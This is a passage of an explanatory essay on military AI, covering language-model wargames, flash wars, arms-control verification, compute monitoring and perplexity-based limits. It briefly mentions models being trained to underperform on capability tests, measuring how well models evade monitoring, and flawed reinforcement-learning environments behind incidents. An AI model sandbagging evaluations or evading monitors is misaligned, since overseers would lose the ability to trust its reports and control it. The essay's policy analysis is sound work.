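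League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their results differed from Payne's, but League and Dawson don't know whether this is because their players could propose any move, while Payne's chose from a list, or because of the lack of an assigned goal. They recommend running a few hundred games with a single model to find out.

The models' training is another possible cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on published texts would therefore have learned mostly from the threats.

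Panda and Reddie conclude that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about human leaders. Existing comparisons suggest that models and humans behave differently. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

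Running more games with the same model would not solve this problem, because every game would have the same bias. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. The models may have been repeating history instead of reasoning about the situation.

The results are still relevant to armed forces that want advice from a model, because they show that a deadline or a differently worded goal can completely change that advice. Either could easily arise in a real crisis. But newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, so a military would have to test the model it uses in many kinds of crisis.

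### Machine speed in conventional war

Automation can also make conventional war harder to control. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how a state might start a war without any leader deciding to. Two countries' underwater or aerial drones might react to each other in unexpected ways, or software might answer a cyberattack with one of its own. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions a widespread fear of "flash wars".

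The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe around a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Most of the value returned the same day. American regulators later introduced automatic pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices moved too quickly, but rival armed forces have no regulator that can pause both sides.

Some military systems already have to act faster than people can. Ships' missile defences and devices that protect tanks from rockets can fire automatically. These are fairly safe because they mostly destroy incoming weapons, although they could mistake an airliner for a missile. The risk would be greater if armed forces gave machines the same freedom to attack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) warned that if people could no longer follow the fighting because it was too fast, they might lose control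 of escalation and find it harder to end a war.

As in nuclear brinkmanship, both sides share this danger and neither fully controls it. But it is much less useful as a threat, because the stakes are lower. Suppose a clash between drones would do 10 units of harm to each side, and the disputed territory is still worth 5. A rival should back down only if the risk of a clash is above 50%, compared with 5% for nuclear war.

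Speed makes the threat even less useful. Brinkmanship gives a rival time to see the danger growing and step back, as the Soviet Union did after almost two weeks of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. If two swarms of drones can start and finish a battle in a minute, neither government has time to step back.

A risk too small to make either side back down can still be serious. Suppose each side has 5 at stake in a crisis, and each crisis has a 20% chance of a clash, which would mean a loss of 10. Each clash has a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, which would mean a further loss of 100. The expected loss from holding out is 2 from the clash and 1 from nuclear war. This total of 3 is less than the 5 at stake, so neither side backs down. But over ten such crises, there is an 89% chance of at least one clash and a 10% chance of nuclear war.

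That 5% is a guess, and nobody has the data to improve it. *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* describes how AI weapons in a small conflict over Taiwan might unintentionally lead to a nuclear exchange, but its scenarios are fictional.

Governments may also give their machines less autonomy than these scenarios assume. According to an assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center, senior American policymakers will probably limit the use of fully autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the danger of escalation. The assessment also puts the fully autonomous weapons planned for Taiwan's defence at least five years from being ready.

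Experts in another wargame, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, wanted to lower the risk instead of using it as a threat. According to Breaking Defense, they advised the United States and its allies to adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused to follow them. A driver who promises to drive carefully usually loses a game of chicken, but the experts' advice makes sense if the main danger is an accidental collision that would benefit neither side.

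## Arms control: what can be limited and checked

A country can adopt safety rules for its own uncrewed ships and aircraft without waiting for a rival. But most limits on weapons require both sides to agree, and each side wants evidence that the other is keeping its promise. Gathering that evidence is called *verification*.

Limits on long-range nuclear missiles were unusually easy to verify. A missile silo is a large concrete shaft in a fixed place, so the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos from space. Checking civilian nuclear plants required visits, but inspectors learned little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or factories. The American and Soviet governments also feared nuclear war enough to accept some limits on their forces.

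Even so, little of the nuclear arms control system is left. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, and that the two sides had already abandoned agreements on intermediate-range missiles, surveillance flights and conventional forces in Europe. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Silos are still easy to count, so the system failed for political reasons. But bad relations don't rule out new agreements. Naomi Egel and Jane Vaynman found in War on the Rocks that states have controlled arms in tense periods as well as calm ones.

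### Seven inspections or three

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides also disputed other points, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

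Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Neither came from a seismologist, as Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He thinks anyone designing limits on AI should study the episode.

A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle the dispute. Suppose seismographs pick up 20 suspicious tremors in a year, four of them are secret tests, and inspectors always recognise a test site when they visit. If they choose among the 20 sites at random, they have an 85% chance of finding at least one test with seven visits and a 51% chance with three. Whether 51% is enough depends on how much a government would lose if it were caught and how useful a few secret tests would be.

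American opponents of the ban also warned that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents assumed it would be easy to dig the cavity and hide the work, while supporters assumed it would be hard. Daley expects the same argument over AI, because people can always think of another way to hide a project, and opponents can present each one as proof that the whole agreement is worthless.

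### Revealing enough but not too much

More inspections would also have given the Americans more chances to spy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

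In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. If we ignore the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first state will keep its promise when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. G is what the first state would gain from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and k is what the programme costs. S is what the two states save through a deal. The watching state can offer these savings as a reward and withdraw them if it discovers cheating.

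Suppose S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. The watching state needs a 17% chance of detecting a secret programme that has a 10% chance of success in each period, and a 79% chance of detecting one that has a 30% chance of success. If the first state can't safely be open enough to give the watching state more than a 50% chance of detection, the two states can limit the slow programme but not the fast one. This is discouraging for AI arms control, because an army can adapt civilian software much faster than it can build a missile.

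In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made other countries think it was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain rejected the inspections that France wanted because they would have revealed British weaknesses, but the great powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count.

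Other scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous for the other side. The test-ban dispute suggests this is too simple, since opponents could keep raising the standard of proof. Daley thinks domestic opposition and fear of spying make each other worse. A government that fears spying releases less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival's hawks then demand more access, which makes the government fear spying even more.

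### Missiles, uranium, drones and models

In their paper for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, study why this conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and they see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

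| | Do military and civilian uses look different? | Is it in wide use? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | No | Several treaties, which satellites helped to verify |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Treaties in 1922 and 1930, without inspections |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Inspections of civilian plants |
| Autonomous drones | Hardly | Yes | No treaty |
| General AI models | No | Yes | No treaty |

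Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last two rows the "dead zone" for arms control. Cyberweapons and modern biotechnology are also in it. The treaty against biological weapons has no permanent inspection system, partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

Autonomous drones are even harder to check than ordinary ones. A drone with a guidance kit looks much the same from outside as one without. An inspector could count a country's drones, and a software update could change how many of them need a pilot hours later.

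Fitting AI into a weapon resembles the final stage of making a nuclear bomb. Coe and Vaynman explain that a ban on producing bomb material is easier to verify than a ban on turning it into weapons. The plants that make the material are large, few and slow. Weapon assembly is a small job that a country could do at almost any military base and disguise as work on ordinary explosives. Training a leading AI model is more like making the material, because it takes a large data centre full of chips. Limits on AI are therefore most likely to be verifiable at data centres.

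A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, nuclear missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, so the Americans no longer needed inspections to tell them apart. Satellites became harder to control in the same period. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle.

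### The proposal for an AI cartel

Both governments had separated missiles from space rockets for practical reasons unrelated to arms control. Vaynman and Volpe want governments to separate military AI from civilian AI deliberately. In their paper for Kreps and colleagues, they propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree on rules that make the two look different. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special hardware and record their reasoning in a form people can read. Members would audit each other's systems and refuse to sell military AI to countries that ignored the rules.

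Companies might join because staying out would cost them money. The American chemical industry took part in the treaty against chemical weapons when it stood to lose up to $600 million a year by being excluded from regulated markets. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if cheating brought no large or lasting advantage and the rules did not expose companies' secrets.

Under this plan, a watermark can prove that a system is military, but a cheat would leave it off, so an unmarked system could still be military. Special hardware would also make AI less useful to armies, which save time and money by using commercial models. The Pentagon does this with GenAI.mil, and the Chinese military has sought servers for DeepSeek. The cartel also couldn't mark a model that a developer had already published. The plan is more realistic for large weapons such as uncrewed warships, because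 other countries can see the hardware and navies already buy it from specialised suppliers.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The best-known proposal for an international AI institution is to model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that such a body inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

The IAEA works somewhat like an auditor. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let inspectors measure it. The inspectors seal stored material, monitor it with cameras, and return to check that nothing is missing. If the figures don't match, the agency can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, but it can't force the country to comply. North Korea blocked inspections, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three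 years later.

Vaynman and Volpe think an agency that inspected general AI models would fail. It would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which would reveal far more than a reactor inspection does. In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn add that the nuclear system depended on a unique worldwide consensus about the danger of one kind of weapon.

In a 2019 article in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, found more to learn from nuclear weapons. He argued that international norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of even a very attractive weapon. He also thought organised groups of experts could help start arms control. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996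 ban on all nuclear tests. He says an AI version would need to work much faster, because the technology would change completely in two decades.

Maas's last lesson is that complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly will sometimes fail in ways that nobody predicted, as nuclear forces did during the Cold War. He therefore thinks a promise of "meaningful human control" over military AI is largely inadequate, because the people in charge may not understand a failure in time to stop it. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had human supervisors. This lesson applies whether or not AI is like a nuclear weapon in other respects, so it is harder to dismiss than an argument for copying the IAEA.

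Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on organisations and treaties that manage widely used technologies. Their examples are the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union, and the treaty on the law of the sea. They argue that existing bodies govern most of the areas where people will use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, and could add AI to their rules. They say that working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions.

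This is persuasive for civilian AI, because airlines and phone companies lose business if their systems don't work with everyone else's, but less so for military AI. The convention that set up the aviation organisation doesn't apply to military aircraft, the telecommunication union leaves countries free to run their own military radio stations, and the law of the sea largely protects warships from foreign enforcement. Standards bodies can help armies test AI properly, but they have little experience of checking what a rival is hiding.

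### Watching chips and data centres

The strongest argument for a nuclear-style agency is that it could monitor computing power instead of the models themselves. In Daley's example, the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of computing power before it starts. Companies would keep records of chip use that nobody could secretly alter. A joint body would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong.

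Such an agreement would provide warning but would not stop either country from training a larger model. Daley thinks both might accept it if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to give it permanent control would have no reason to warn anyone. The plan therefore needs something that verification can't create, like the shared fear that supported nuclear agreements.

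In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking AI training by having chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later explain how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an undeclared run used 2% of the chips in a country's registered data centres, a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

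Sampling doesn't help with chips that inspectors don't know about, and smugglers have already moved many of those. A developer could also spread a training run across several companies or countries to keep each part below the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer obey the rule and still build what it was meant to catch. If computing needs keep halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a threshold that catches a certain model today will miss an equally good one in two years, when training it takes an eighth of the computing power. Models can also do more without new training if they run longer on each question.

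Even simple records can reveal secrets. Daley notes that a series of totals might reveal how often a company runs experiments, while breakdowns might reveal how reliable a country's data centres are. A rival could use AI to analyse these records alongside satellite images and job advertisements. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that new monitoring technology doesn't necessarily make agreements easier, because the same information can bring a military advantage. If states were also threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, they could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

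Daley's answer is to require *filterability*, which means that inspectors should be able to get the answer to one question, such as whether a run stayed below the threshold, and the inspected country should be able to check what information the inspectors took away. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a determined intelligence service.

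Inspectors also have to detect cheating before a developer has trained a banned model and copied it, because after that they can only report the violation. Daley therefore wants continuous checks during training. The penalties he proposes would start with extra inspections and could extend to losing access to the other country's market.

### Choosing what to count

Computing power is only one possible unit for a limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, but there was no agreed way to measure their speed. Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies compare their models by *perplexity*. They could set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each could promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor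 its models.

Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about text it has not seen before. It comes from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on its internal source code and publishes the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, a perplexity of roughly 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

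A better algorithm lets a developer improve a model while staying under a limit on computing power, but it also lowers perplexity, so a perplexity limit would cover that improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

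Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but described three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit. The most basic is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples:

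| OpenAI model | Perplexity | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training to worsen the perplexity score without weakening the model. Companies that reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

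Governments have had the same trouble with ships and missiles. After the 1922 naval treaty limited battleships, navies competed to build cruisers just below the size limit. The first Soviet-American missile agreement, in 1972, counted launchers, so both sides put several warheads on each missile. But the naval treaty saved its members from an expensive battleship race for more than a decade, so an imperfect unit of measurement can be worth using if governments expect to revise it.

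Kaplan would add measures of what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they would be harder for outsiders to check. A developer could train a model to do badly on a capability test, and only the developer knows how much faster its research is going. Perplexity has a similar problem if each company tests its models on its own secret text, because the scores can't be compared directly.

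The exchange also shows, on a small scale, the conflict between openness and secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but decided that common safety measures were more urgent. A government that published such figures would have much more to lose, because it would reveal its position to a possible enemy as well as to a competitor.

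### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement doesn't define human control or provide any way to check it, but it is valuable because it shows that China and the United States were both willing to acknowledge the same danger in military AI.

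The United States has also promoted voluntary rules through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The original text included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it before other governments signed up.

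A separate series of international summits on military AI has lost support. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a plan of action. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014, under a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The participants adopted 11 general principles in 2019. In 2023 they told their expert group to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Many countries favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulating the rest. The UN secretary-general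 also called for a binding treaty by 2026.

Supporters of a treaty have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution that led to consultations in New York the following May. In November 2025, 156 countries supported another resolution in a General Assembly committee, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

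A majority of states could write a treaty without the major military powers, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion. They might reject a ban on autonomous drones for the same reason, since the drones would be even more useful than mines to a small country facing a large army.

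### Promises with little reward for cheating

Coe and Vaynman's condition suggests that an agreement could last without intrusive inspections if states have little to gain from cheating in secret. The right-hand side of the formula is then close to zero or negative, and a state will keep its promise even if nobody can check.

A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control comes close to meeting this test. Leaders already want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. A government that secretly broke the promise couldn't use its automated system to coerce a rival, because a threat works only if the rival knows about it. Perimeter shows that there is still some temptation to cheat, since a secret system can reassure leaders who fear a first strike. The temptation would be strongest for countries with small, vulnerable arsenals. Maas's warning also applies, because a president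 who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation has only nominal control.

Rules for avoiding accidents are another good candidate. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance, to signal their intentions and not to stage mock attacks on each other. They also met every year to discuss incidents. Diplomats call steps like these *confidence-building measures*. They make accidental war less likely without limiting weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a version for autonomous ships and aircraft in 2021. With such a rule, which the players in RAND's wargame badly needed, commanders could know, for example, how an uncrewed aircraft will behave when another aircraft approaches, and what shooting down the uncrewed one would mean.

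The other side can see violations of these rules as they happen, so inspectors don't need to read anyone's software. The rules are useful if military AI is like electricity, because many navies will have uncrewed ships and they will often meet. They are also useful if it is like nuclear weapons, because they make an accidental crisis less likely. They don't prevent deliberate risk-taking. In 2014 the United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but Chinese pilots have since made many dangerous approaches to American aircraft. Governments can also refuse to use hotlines, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he wouldn't take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

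Thorough testing also makes sense under both comparisons, because an army benefits from knowing that its weapons work, whatever its rivals do. But an army that expects an enormous advantage from being first might skip the tests and hide that it had done so.

The case for monitoring large training runs depends much more on whether military AI resembles nuclear weapons. Monitoring would be valuable if a single project could produce a sudden and dangerous lead. If military AI is more like electricity, monitoring would cover a few data centres closely while armies gained most of their strength from older models that anyone could download. Governments could still start by jointly testing monitoring methods, as the seismologists did, because the tests would cost little and a later agreement might need those methods.

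Both comparisons suggest that a general ban on autonomous weapons would work poorly. If the technology is like electricity, too many countries will have it and too many civilian products will use it for a ban to be practical. A ban modelled on nuclear treaties would need weapons that inspectors could count, but a banned drone may differ from a legal one by only a few lines of code. A narrower ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed ships and aircraft has better prospects, because few countries have nuclear weapons and most of them already want people in charge of them. The main obstacle would be Russia, which says it has already tested Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear weapon.
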